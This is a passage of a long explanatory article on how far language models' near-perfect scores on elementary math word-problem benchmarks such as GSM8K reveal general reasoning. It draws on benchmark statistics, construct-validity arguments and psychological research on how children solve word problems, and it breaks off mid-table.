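# What Competence at Elementary Math Problems Does and Does Not Reveal About General Reasoning

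## The problems, the benchmarks and the inferences drawn from them

Elementary math problems are questions that a schoolchild can answer by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Many are word problems, in which the solver reads a short description of a situation, such as a party or a farm, and works out a missing quantity from those given. Since about 2021, researchers have used large collections of word problems to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models failed most of the problems at first and now solve nearly all of them. Many people have taken the rising scores as a sign that the models were learning to reason. The claims drawn from such scores can range from "this program can do these sums" to "this program is intelligent", and a score that is evidence for the first may be no evidence for the second.

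### What the tests contain

Researchers most often use GSM8K, a collection of roughly 8,500 problems whose name is short for "grade school math" and the problem count. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, introduced it. In one sample problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and the solver must find how many each person gets if 16 people share them equally. Four batches make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Each calculation is easy, but the solver has to decide which one comes next and carry its result forward, and an error at any step makes the answer wrong. The solver also has to know that a dozen is 12, because the problem doesn't say so.

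Every GSM8K problem takes between two and eight steps to solve, and Cobbe and colleagues designed the set so that "a bright middle school student" could solve every problem. Human workers wrote the problems, and the designers tried to avoid ones that share a template or differ only in surface details. About 7,500 problems are for training models and 1,000 are for testing them. Solutions are graded only on whether the final number matches the answer key, and Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

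GSM8K's answer key also contains errors. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", which introduced the benchmark, estimates that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, yet one of the three samples it prints has a wrong answer. In that problem, six people at a party share 36 sodas. Three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five. They drink 22 in total, which leaves 14, but the printed solution adds an extra 3 to the total and gets 11. A solver who answers such a problem correctly in a test loses the mark, which is one reason not to expect scores of exactly 100%.

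*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) classifies GSM8K's items as standard problems, which can be solved by applying arithmetic directly to the given numbers. The paper reviews 213 studies of language models on word problems and finds GSM8K in 146 of them.

SVAMP, a set of still easier problems, came out of doubt about whether the programs that preceded today's models really solved such problems. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) took two standard collections and deleted the question from each test problem, leaving only the story. The best program produced the expected answer for 77.7% of one collection and 64.4% of the other. They then built a solver that ignored word order, and it got 77.9% and 51.2%. This solver tended to base its answer on a single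 word. It multiplied correctly when a problem said that John delivered 3 letters at every house and visited 8 houses. But it also multiplied when the problem said that he delivered 3 letters at every house and 24 in all, and asked for the number of houses, so it answered 72.

For SVAMP, Patel and colleagues made small changes to existing problems so that habits like this would fail. In one problem, Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3. The solver has to find how many pens Jack has now in one version and how many Mary has in another. In a third, Mary gives the pens to Jack. None of the problems goes beyond fourth-grade level, but the best programs of 2021 solved fewer than half of them.

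Published results often include two harder tests alongside these, neither of them elementary. MATH has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Language models at first solved between 2.9% and 6.9% of them, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers find that large language models struggle with math*. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. Its questions rate between 2 and 6 on the ten-point difficulty scale in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, where 1 is an easy word problem. Competition problems usually require the solver to find an idea, while a GSM8K problem requires only the right arithmetic in the right order, so a finding about one kind of test may not apply to the other.

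### From STUDENT to saturation

Computers have been solving word problems since 1964, when Daniel Bobrow described a program named STUDENT in his doctoral thesis. *Does a language model "understand" high school math?* (Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues, 2024) explains how such programs worked. A programmer wrote sentence templates with empty slots, such as "[owner] has [number] [objects]", and attached an equation to each. Given a text in which John has 5 apples and gives 2 to Mary, the program filled the slots, picked out the rule for giving things away and computed 5 − 2. This worked well only within a narrow range of phrasing, because nobody could write rules for every way of telling the story. From 2014 researchers switched to statistical programs that learned from examples which equation best fitted a text. A few years later came neural networks, which treated the task as translation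 from English into equations. Patel and colleagues found that these networks could answer problems even when the question was removed.

General-purpose language models then overtook the specialised solvers. Strohmaier and colleagues cite results in which OpenAI's GPT-3, with no special preparation, solved 66% of SVAMP but only 16% of GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on GSM8K's practice problems and added a second model, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. The system wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. OpenAI reported that the system scored 55% on a sample of problems on which a small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%.

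Extending the trend in their results, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that without the verifier, a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to reach 80%. GPT-3 had 175 billion. They called the extrapolation naive, and it assumed that the training method and the practice problems would stay the same, but both later changed. *No Second Run* (2026) reports a score of 92.80% for a model with 30 billion parameters, some 300,000 times fewer than the estimate.

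The strongest models now have similar, near-perfect scores on GSM8K, a pattern usually called saturation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, list eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with scores between 96.0% and 97.8%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that any model reaches. They measure how close the scores are with exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth scores divided by the uncertainty of that gap. The result runs from 0 to 1, and they count 0.7 or more as high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied were highly saturated. GSM8K gets a value above 0.8 even if R is calculated from the full gap between first and eighth in Chen and colleagues' list. However, the formula assumes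 a lot of uncertainty, since it treats a test of 1,000 questions as though it had about 32. Under ordinary statistics, a gap of 1.8 points on 1,000 questions is small but detectable.

Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation can be a good sign. If a test validly measures some ability, scores clustered near the top may mean that the models have mastered it. They may also mean only that the test can no longer detect the models' remaining weaknesses, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

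Developers have meanwhile moved on to harder problems. Scores on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, are also near the ceiling. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no published MATH-500 score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, but notes that developers may drop a test for reasons other than saturation. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, and AI systems have since progressed to research-level mathematics.

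### How a model learns to solve them

A language model writes text one fragment at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, given the text so far, then selects one to add. A base model has learned only to predict text, from an enormous body of existing writing that probably includes textbooks and worked solutions. The 92.80% in *No Second Run* is for a base model.

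Developers usually train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it worked answers to imitate, as Cobbe and colleagues did with GSM8K's practice problems. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the kinds that succeeded more likely. Word problems suit this method because their answers are numbers, which a program can check instantly. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on text prediction, then with reinforcement learning.

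Most current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. Each fragment the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so a written step can work like a note on scratch paper. The effect was already large in 2021. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

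How a model was trained affects what its score is evidence of. If it was fine-tuned on GSM8K's training problems, a high score shows what practice on one kind of problem can do. A base model's score is harder to attribute, because it could come from broad skill at predicting text or from the many word problems in the training text. Reinforcement learning might teach a model habits that are useful elsewhere, such as checking a result, or it might only improve performance on problems with short numerical answers.

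### What "general reasoning" can mean

Cobbe and colleagues presented GSM8K as a test of "informal reasoning ability", and OpenAI used the phrase "commonsense multistep reasoning" in its announcement. Strohmaier and colleagues object that "mathematical reasoning", the usual label in computer science, means something different to mathematics educators. People who disagree about whether language models reason are often talking about different abilities.

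Some people take general reasoning to mean reliable multi-step inference, which requires getting every step in a chain right, every time. A solver who gets 99% of steps right finishes an eight-step problem without a mistake only about 92% of the time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured this kind of consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and kept only material on which at least one recent model had made a mistake. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four variants correctly on all four tries in only 85.8% of the groups.

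Misread images, not arithmetic, were the main cause of wrong answers, accounting for 73% of them across all 18 models in the study. On the mathematical and algorithmic groups, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed the sixteen-try standard 98.3% of the time. That reliability can depend heavily on written reasoning, though. Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on the same groups when its reasoning effort was turned down from high to low. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that were difficult for models, so these figures don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

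"General reasoning" can also mean the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without a practised method. GSM8K is a weak test of this because its stories vary but its problems use the same few operations, and a model may have trained on many similar ones. When a heavily trained model solves a two-step problem, it is probably not working out a new method, as a child does when meeting such a problem for the first time.

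A third meaning is competence across domains, such as reading a contract, diagnosing a faulty pump or planning a journey with three connections. A solver could be perfectly reliable at arithmetic and still do badly at these tasks because it lacks the relevant knowledge. GSM8K doesn't test contract reading or pump diagnosis, so using its scores as evidence of this kind of generality depends on some link between arithmetic and other domains.

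### Six inferences from a score

When a model scores 97% on GSM8K, people draw conclusions of at least six kinds. From the most modest to the most ambitious, they are:

1. The model solved these items.
2. It can solve fresh items of the same kind.
3. It represents the situation that the text describes.
4. It reasons well in other domains.
5. Whatever raised its score raised its other abilities too.
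6. It is generally intelligent.

A benchmark score shows fairly directly how many items the model solved, although the answer key may contain errors and flawed reasoning sometimes produces right answers. To conclude that the model can solve new problems, one must also rule out contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts that some models lost up to 8 points on a newly written set that mirrors GSM8K, though leading models lost little or nothing.

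Representing the situation means keeping track of who has what and what happens to it, rather than matching words to operations. The programs that answered with the question deleted show that a respectable score is possible without representing the situation. Those programs were far weaker than current models, so their results don't establish that current models also score well without doing so.

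The claim that models good at arithmetic are also good at, say, law is easy to confuse with the claim that the training that improved a model's arithmetic also improved its legal reasoning. A large model with varied training might be strong in both subjects even if extra arithmetic practice does nothing for its legal reasoning. Comparing many models at one point in time can support the first claim, but the second needs an experiment that changes the training and looks for effects in other subjects.

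A claim of general intelligence requires the most evidence, since it covers reliability, unfamiliar problems and many domains at once. The order of the inferences is only rough at the upper end, because someone could accept that mathematical training improves other abilities and still doubt that the model represents anything.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this difficulty long before computer scientists did, because they also test for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Correlations between test scores provide part of the evidence for it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to mathematics benchmarks. If MATH, AIME and similar tests all measure mathematical reasoning, a model's scores on them should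 tend to agree (convergent validity) and should agree less with its scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, holds that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. Anyone who interprets a score should set out each step from the observed answers to the conclusion and support it with evidence. For GSM8K, the marking has to be sound and the 1,000 test items have to be a fair sample of grade-school problems. A claim about general reasoning also requires evidence that the skill extends beyond such problems, which even strong evidence on the first two points doesn't provide. Kane expects more ambitious interpretations to meet a heavier burden of proof, so each of the six inferences needs its own argument.

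Few benchmark papers argue their case in that much detail. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Reasoning was among the most common targets, at 18.5% of the benchmarks. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many of these classifications required judgement, and agreement was moderate on the 46 papers that two reviewers coded separately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

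Bean and colleagues also used GSM8K as an example and judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math questions, though they thought contamination had probably inflated scores over the years. They asked for more clarity about the step from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Cobbe and colleagues had attributed the problems' difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a single score cannot show how much a model uses each. Bean and colleagues suggested rating every problem by how much it requires each skill.

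## How people solve word problems: studies of the solving process

Since at least the early 1980s, psychologists have asked how much of a word problem's difficulty lies in reading it and how much in reasoning about it, mostly by studying schoolchildren. In most accounts, as Strohmaier and colleagues describe them, a solver first builds a situation model, a mental representation of what the text describes, and then turns it into a mathematical model such as 3 + 5. But a solver can also skip the situation model and calculate directly from the numbers and keywords. Both routes often lead to the same answer, so researchers also looked at which problems children get wrong, what they remember of the text and where their eyes go as they read.

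### From text to answer

In 1985, Walter Kintsch and James Greeno published an influential account of how people solve word problems, combining a theory of how people understand texts with a theory of how children solve arithmetic problems. Fletcher (1985), in *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems*, turned the account into WORDPRO, a computer program that simulates a third grader and displays the contents of its memory at each step. In one of its problems, Joe had three marbles, Tom then gave him five more, and the solver has to find how many Joe has now.

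WORDPRO reads one sentence at a time because its short-term memory, like a child's, is small. From the first sentence it creates a record of a set, with slots for the kind of object (marbles), the number (3), the owner (Joe) and the time (past). From the second it creates another set, the five marbles Joe received. The verb "gave" matches a stored pattern for transfers, with places for a starting set, a transferred set and a result. The program puts the three marbles in the first place and the five in the second, and keeps a request in memory for the missing result. The third sentence supplies the set of marbles Joe has now, with its number marked as the goal. This set fits the request and completes the pattern, which triggers a calculation. WORDPRO puts three imaginary blocks in its memory, adds five more and counts eight.

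Only the last step is arithmetic. Fletcher made the earlier steps easier by giving the program the meaning of each sentence in a formal notation instead of English. The program solved all 14 types of problem he designed it for, which shows that these steps are sufficient for someone who has already understood the sentences, but not whether children actually take them.

WORDPRO stops once it has counted the blocks, but people can also check their answers. *Inhibition Is Key* (Jaffe, 2024) summarises a longer sequence of steps, proposed by the education researcher Lieven Verschaffel and colleagues in 2010, that ends with the solver judging whether the answer is appropriate. For example, Joe should end up with more marbles than he started with, so an answer of two would be wrong.

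In this account, the solver's model leaves out most of the situation. *Comprehending Word Arithmetic Problems* (Kintsch, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the theory, points out that someone reading a story might wonder why Joe gave his marbles away, while someone solving a problem needs only the sets, their owners and their sizes. If the text mentions that the marbles are blue, the colour enters the solver's record of the text but does not affect the representation used for calculating.

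Kintsch also noticed that solvers rely on conventions. When Joe has three marbles, Tom has five and the question is how many they have altogether, the solver assumes that those two sets make up the total. The assumption doesn't follow logically from the text, and Kintsch thought it was justified only within the conventions of word problems. So even a solver who does everything right is following rules learned at school.

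Other researchers wanted models to represent more of the story. In Kurt Reusser's model, for example, the solver works out the order of events and what the characters are trying to do. *Semantic congruence in arithmetic* (2023) distinguishes two main approaches to word problems, schema theories and situation-model theories, and puts Kintsch's work in the first group. Others use "situation model" for both, so a claim that a solver has built one doesn't specify how much of the story the solver has represented.

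### Same arithmetic, different difficulty

Mary Riley, Greeno and Joan Heller sorted one-step addition and subtraction problems into three families in 1983. In a change problem, something happens to a quantity; in a combine problem, two quantities make up a whole; and in a compare problem, one quantity exceeds another. Each family divides further by which quantity is unknown, for a total of 18 types. Vicente, Orrantia and Verschaffel list them in *Influence of situational and conceptual rewording on word problem solving* (2007). All four problems below have the answer 8 − 5 = 3.

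| Family | Unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Result | Joe has 8 marbles and gives Tom 5. How many are left? |
| Change | Start | Tom gives Joe 5 marbles, so Joe now has 8. How many did he have before? |
| Combine | One part | Joe and Tom have 8 marbles between them, and 5 are Tom's. How many are Joe's? |
| Compare | Reference quantity | Joe has 8 marbles, which is 5 more than Tom. How many does Tom have? |

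Kintsch and Greeno's account explains some of the differences in difficulty between these types. When the starting number is unknown, WORDPRO can't begin by laying out blocks for it. It first has to reinterpret the story, treating the unknown start and the gift as two parts of the final eight. The program applies rules 20 times in this case, compared with 15 when the result is unknown.

Children's scores on word problems vary far more than the difficulty of the arithmetic. In *The role of understanding in solving word problems* (1988), Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues gave first graders all 18 types of problem, both as stories and as plain arithmetic. In one story, Mary has 6 marbles, John has 2, and the child must say how many fewer John has. *The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (Koedinger and Nathan, 2004) reports that only 27% of the answers were right, although every child could do 6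 − 2. The children did worse on the story version for 14 of the 18 types and equally well on both versions for the other four.

In *Factors affecting the difficulty of comparison-type word problems in primary mathematics*, Kónya and Vértessy (2026) gave 651 Hungarian third and fourth graders word problems that required no calculation. Every problem used the numbers 33 and 3, and pupils only had to write the correct operation sign between them. Almost 99% could work out 33 − 3 on its own. Yet on the five problems that required subtraction, the share who chose it ranged from 94% for a change problem with an unknown result to 61% for a compare problem with an unknown reference quantity.

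The gap was wider for multiplication. In one problem, the narrator's brother collected 33 shells, which was "a third of my shells", and pupils had to find how many the narrator had. Although 88% of pupils could multiply 33 by 3, only 34% chose multiplication for this problem, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four signs.

WORDPRO doesn't reproduce all of these differences. Fletcher expected children to find a problem harder if it required more rules, more searches of long-term memory or more items held in mind. A combine problem that asks for the total of two sets and a compare problem that asks for the difference between them score exactly the same on these measures, yet first graders generally find compare problems harder. Vicente and colleagues write that many such findings didn't fit the computer models, partly because the models included only a sketchy account of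 how children process the text.

### Correct solutions to misread problems

Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues thought that much of the difficulty came from language. They asked children to recall each problem before or after solving it, and to supply the final question for incomplete problems. Children who solved a problem correctly tended to recall its structure accurately and to ask an appropriate question. The wrong answers were "correct solutions to miscomprehended problems", and the misreadings were systematic. Children had particular trouble with "some", "altogether" and phrases of the form "more marbles than".

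A child who takes "Tom has five more marbles than Joe" to mean that Tom has five marbles will answer five when asked how many Tom has, which is correct for the problem as the child understood it. A teacher who sees only the answer may conclude that the child can't add, when the child misunderstood "five more marbles than."

Testing recall before children solve the problem gives better evidence that the misreading came before the error. A child who has already given a wrong answer may misremember the text to fit that answer, and the psychologist Elsbeth Stern, in a German account of the study, describes the children as adapting the text to the error.

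Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues also reproduced the children's errors in a computer simulation by changing how the program interpreted language while leaving its knowledge of sets intact. Misreading alone could therefore produce these errors, though some children may have made them for another reason.

If language is the obstacle, clearer wording should help, and in one well-known experiment it did. Koedinger and Nathan report that when nursery-school children heard about 5 birds and 3 worms, only 17% answered correctly when asked how many more birds than worms there were, compared with 83% when asked how many birds wouldn't get a worm. But the second question may do more than clarify the first. It also suggests pairing each bird with a worm and counting the birds left over, which young children find easier than subtracting.

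Vicente and colleagues compared two ways of rewording a problem, enriching its story and spelling out how its quantities were related. In their first experiment, 208 pupils in grades three to five solved two-step change problems in standard and reworded versions. Only spelling out the relations improved scores, mostly among younger children and on harder problems. A second experiment tested stories with more detail about the timing and causes of events, and these did not help either. The extra length of the stories did not explain the result.

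Earlier studies of richer stories had conflicting results. One found that they made compare problems easier for first graders, but Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues found no benefit. Together, the experiments suggest that children often understand who is in the story and what happens, but miss how the quantities are related. A child could picture Joe, Tom and the marbles and still not see that the unknown number and the five make up the eight.

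### Keywords and the consistency effect

Direct translation means choosing a calculation from the numbers and keywords without representing the situation. A solver using it might treat "more" as an instruction to add. That works on some problems and fails on others, which gives researchers a way to detect it. Van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues (2009), in *The consistency effect depends on markedness*, explain the method with supermarket prices, as in the following pair:

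- A bottle of wine costs 7 euros at Aldi. At Boni it costs 2 euros more than at Aldi. How much do 4 bottles cost at Boni?
- A bottle of wine costs 7 euros at Aldi. This is 2 euros more than at Boni. How much do 4 bottles cost at Boni?

In the first problem, "more" correctly suggests addition, so a bottle at Boni costs 7 + 2 = 9 euros and four cost 36. In the second, Boni is cheaper, so a bottle there costs 7 − 2 = 5 euros and four cost 20. Someone who adds whenever the text contains "more" will answer 36 again. People make more errors and take longer on problems of the second kind. Psychologists call this the consistency effect because it depends on whether the keyword is consistent with the required operation.

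Slower and less accurate answers could simply mean that the second sentence is harder to read. Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, looked for more direct evidence of how people solve such problems by comparing undergraduates who made errors on inconsistent problems with those who didn't. They hypothesized that unsuccessful solvers planned their calculations from selected numbers and keywords, while successful solvers planned from a model of the situation.

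The first experiment recorded the students' eye movements. Solvers who translate directly should look mainly at the numbers and words such as "more", while those who build a model should also spend time on the names, because they need to know which shop is which. The second experiment tested memory for the meaning of each problem and for its exact wording. Someone who has modelled the wine problem should remember that Boni is cheaper, even after forgetting the wording. Hegarty and colleagues concluded that both experiments supported their hypothesis.

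The division into two kinds of solver may be too simple. Van der Schoot and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Dutch children aged 10 to 12 and compared the 20 best solvers among 60 with the 20 worst. When an inconsistent problem used "more than", the weaker group reread the important parts longer and more often than on a consistent problem, but made no more errors. When it used "less than", which is harder to process, they didn't reread more and did make more errors. The researchers concluded that weaker solvers can also build a model of the problem, but do so only when the wording is easier. The same child may solve two similar-looking problems in different ways.

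Kónya and Vértessy also found a large consistency effect, with average scores of 82% on consistent compare problems and 50% on inconsistent ones. But their inconsistent problems were more likely to have an unknown reference quantity, which is hard in itself. Among problems with the same operation and the same kind of unknown, the gap shrinks to 77% against 72% for subtraction but is still 72% against 40% for division. The order of the numbers differs within both pairs, so even these figures don't perfectly isolate the keyword's effect.

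Keywords can mislead adults too. Jaffe tested 105 undergraduates at the University of Maryland and found that they did significantly worse on problems that conflicted with either of two rules: matching "more" with addition and "less" with subtraction, or using every number in the text. In interviews, the vast majority said they believed in both rules, and they remembered classroom experiences that may have taught them these rules. His results suggest that the errors came more from failing to suppress a practised response than from weak reading or arithmetic.

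Keyword rules persist partly because they often work at first. In The Hechinger Report's *Why schools are teaching math word problems all wrong*, Sarah Powell, a researcher at the University of Texas, says that keywords fail 90% of the time on multi-step problems. But for first graders, they point to the correct choice between adding and subtracting more than half of the time. A person who relied on keywords alone would therefore probably do badly on GSM8K's multi-step problems. People can also use other shortcuts, such as recognising a familiar type of problem and repeating the calculation that worked before.

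### The captain's age and the sawn planks

The problems so far are all standard ones, like those in GSM8K. Researchers in mathematics education also use "problematic problems", where direct arithmetic goes wrong because real-world facts matter or because no sensible answer exists. The most famous comes from a French study published by the research institute IREM in 1980. A ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and the question is how old the captain is. Strohmaier and colleagues report that 78% of the first and second graders calculated an answer, such as 26 + 10 = 36.

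Reusser recorded one pupil's thinking on a similar question, which asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs. The pupil added the numbers and got 130, which was "too big". Subtracting gave 120, which was still too big. Dividing gave 25, and the pupil settled on that. The pupil rejected two answers by knowing roughly how old shepherds are, and so made the final check that WORDPRO lacks, but never questioned whether the numbers had anything to do with the shepherd's age.

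A subtler example comes from a 1994 study by Verschaffel, Erik De Corte and Sabien Lasure. Steve buys four planks, each 2.5 metres long, and the solver must say how many 1-metre planks he can get from them. Four times 2.5 is 10, but each plank yields only two 1-metre pieces and a half-metre offcut, so the realistic answer is 8. Strohmaier and colleagues contrast this with four containers that each hold 2.5 litres of water, which would fill ten 1-litre bottles. The numbers are the same in both problems, so the solver has to know that leftover water can be combined to fill a bottle, while two offcuts don't make a single plank.

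A wrong answer to the plank problem doesn't prove that the solver skipped the situation model. The solver in Kintsch's model records objects, numbers and owners, but not the fact that two half-metre offcuts don't make a one-metre plank. Someone could therefore represent the planks faithfully in his sense and still answer 10. To reach 8, the solver must also represent what happens when Steve saws the wood, and consider it relevant to a mathematics question.

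Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematics educator, called this behaviour the "suspension of sense-making" in 1991. On this view, pupils learn to treat word problems as a cue for arithmetic and stop asking whether the story or the answer makes sense. The Colorado Department of Education's advice to teachers describes this as students' primary difficulty with word problems. That fits poorly with evidence from Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues, in which children went wrong because they misunderstood a phrase, then sensibly solved the problem as they understood it. The two explanations may apply to different errors, since a pupil can add sheep to goats without misreading anything.

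Others reply that the pupils are responding sensibly to the lesson, if not to the situation in the problem. Strohmaier and colleagues suggest that pupils may know that the calculation giving 36 is a silly way to find a captain's age, but also know that a mathematics question calls for a number. If a teacher has never set a problem without an answer, the rule "use the numbers you are given" has always worked, and an adult who asks about the captain seems to be asking the same kind of question. This explanation fits Jaffe's undergraduates, who traced their rules to the classroom, and Kintsch's point that even an ordinary question about a total requires the solver to fill in what the text leaves unsaid.

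The disagreement is mostly about what children can do when they aren't following classroom rules. The 78% figure can't resolve the disagreement, because it measures what children did when a question seemed to require a number. If the reply is right, the same children should reason better when the task looks less like a school exercise.

Changing the setting of a problem can improve performance, sometimes by a lot. Koedinger and Nathan describe a 1987 study in which Brazilian third graders did much better at finding the price of 40 pencils at 3 cents each than at calculating 3 × 40. American third graders given the same materials did better on story problems only in certain cases, such as money problems with multiples of 25, the value in cents of a quarter. Other research in Brazil found that people tended to calculate aloud when given everyday problems and to use less effective written methods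 when given symbols.

These results show that the form of a question can hide a child's ability, which supports part of the reply to Schoenfeld. But all the problems had ordinary answers, and a child who correctly works out the price of pencils might still give an age for the captain. A different kind of test would be needed to find out whether children reject nonsensical questions once they know they are allowed to.

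### What a correct answer leaves open

Koedinger and Nathan found that students beginning algebra used different methods to solve the same problem. The students also did better on simple algebra stories than on the equivalent equations. In one story, Ted multiplied his hourly wage by the 6 hours he had worked, added $66 in tips and found that he had earned $81.90. Some students found the wage by writing and solving an equation. Others worked backwards, subtracting the tips to get $15.90 and dividing by 6 to get $2.65. Others guessed a wage, tested it and adjusted the guess. All three methods can produce a correct answer, and the students' written work often showed which one they had used.

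With Joe's marbles, there may be no written work to examine. A child who answers eight may have represented the gift and counted the result, as WORDPRO does, or may have added because the week's lesson was on addition. Kónya and Vértessy note that teachers often use word problems to practise an operation the class has just learned. Stern writes that teachers are well aware that pupils can solve word problems correctly without understanding them. So even in people, a correct answer to a standard problem doesn't show how the solver reached it.

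We can infer more about how someone solved a problem when a shortcut is less likely to give the right answer. Someone who answers 20 to the second wine problem did not simply add because they saw the word "more", and someone who gets eight planks took the offcuts into account, unless they remembered the answer from seeing the puzzle before.

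## The same problems given to people and to language models

Psychologists know which wordings cause children to make which errors, so a child's mistakes can reveal something about how the child reads and calculates. Researchers have tried the same method on language models, giving them problems designed to draw out particular errors that people make.

### Child-like errors in small models

In *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* (2024), Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues divided solving a word problem into three steps: comprehending the text, planning the calculations and carrying them out. They built a separate test for each step from 500 pairs of problems. As far as possible, the two problems in a pair differed only in one feature known to affect children's performance, so a consistent gap in scores would suggest that this feature was the cause.

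To avoid problems that the models had already seen in training, a program generated new ones. It picked a chain of relations (someone owns something, buys more, has fewer than someone else), filled in names, objects and numbers, and turned each relation into a sentence using a handwritten template. GPT-3.5 Turbo then corrected the grammar. In one problem, Avery has 15 desks and buys 18 more, Natalie has 16 fewer desks than Avery, and the solver must say how many Natalie has.

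The comprehension test tested for the consistency effect. In the desk problem, "fewer" correctly suggests subtraction. The other version would read "Avery has 16 more desks than Natalie," which describes the same situation with a misleading keyword. The planning test contrasted change problems, in which people give or receive objects, with compare problems that used identical arithmetic. The calculation test used pairs of one-step problems with three-digit numbers, and only one problem in each pair required carrying or borrowing.

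Opedal and colleagues tested four base models and a version of each that was trained further to follow instructions. All eight are small by today's standards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four instruction-trained versions when they wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Consistent / inconsistent | Change / compare | No carry / carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 66.8 / 38.6 | 69.6 / 40.8 | 72.4 / 71.0 |
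| LLaMA2 13B | 67.0 / 28.6 | 79.4 / 48.0 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8 / 33.6 | 83.4 / 52.0 | 78.6 / 75.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 85.4 / 71.6 | 98.2 / 83.8 | 97.0 / 94.6 |

Misleading keywords lowered every model's score, by 10 to 38 points when the models wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, the gap was at most 6 points, but they got few problems right in either version. Compare problems were also harder than change problems for most models, although one base model, Mistral 7B, scored 9 points higher on compare problems than on change problems when it wrote out its reasoning.

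The consistency effect may also explain some of the gap in the planning result. The program randomly chose consistent or inconsistent wording for each comparison, so about half of the comparisons contained a misleading keyword.

The third test showed no reliable effect of carrying. The LLaMA2 models did 5 to 7 points worse on carry problems when they answered immediately, but with written reasoning the differences were small and went in both directions. Children find carrying hard partly because they must hold a digit in mind while they work on the next column, and a language model doesn't have the same kind of limited working memory. If the models had solved the problems as children do at every step, they should have struggled with carrying too.

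Opedal and colleagues suggest that the shared errors may come from the training text. Adults wrote most of it, and adults also find inconsistent wording harder, so their writing may contain fewer such sentences or more mistakes about them. The carry effect may be weaker in adults and so appear less in what they write. On this explanation, a model can acquire a human pattern of errors without whatever causes the pattern in humans. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, had raised the same possibility about GPT-3. They found that the model reproduced several human quirks with numbers, such as associating small numbers with the left and large ones with the right, and asked whether it had imitated these effects or reinvented them.

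Opedal and colleagues didn't test any children, so their results show whether each effect is present in the models but not whether it is as large as it is in children. Nobody seems to have published a replication on later models. A replication might find little, because the effects appear as patterns of errors and later models may make few errors on these problems.

### OpenAI's models on 287 problems

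Strohmaier and colleagues approached the models as mathematics educators. Of the 213 studies in their review, only three reused classic problems from research on how people solve word problems. They therefore ran their own test, with 100 random problems each from GSM8K and SVAMP, 48 from mathematics education and 39 from the classic studies of problematic problems. They sorted these into standard problems and three types of problematic problem:

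- *Contextual* problems need real-world knowledge. Steve's planks are an example.
- *Weird* problems have a clear answer but an unrealistic story, such as one about the last 27 unicorns in the world.
- *Nonsensical* problems lack necessary information or describe something impossible. The captain's age is the best-known case.

They gave every problem five times to four OpenAI models, and later to GPT-5, with the single instruction "You're solving a mathematical word problem". One researcher coded all the answers by hand, and a second coded a sample, with good agreement (0.84, where 1 is perfect). For contextual problems, an acceptable answer had to take the real situation into account. For nonsensical ones, the model had to decline to answer or repair the problem, for example by stating an assumption. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers.

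| Problem set | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
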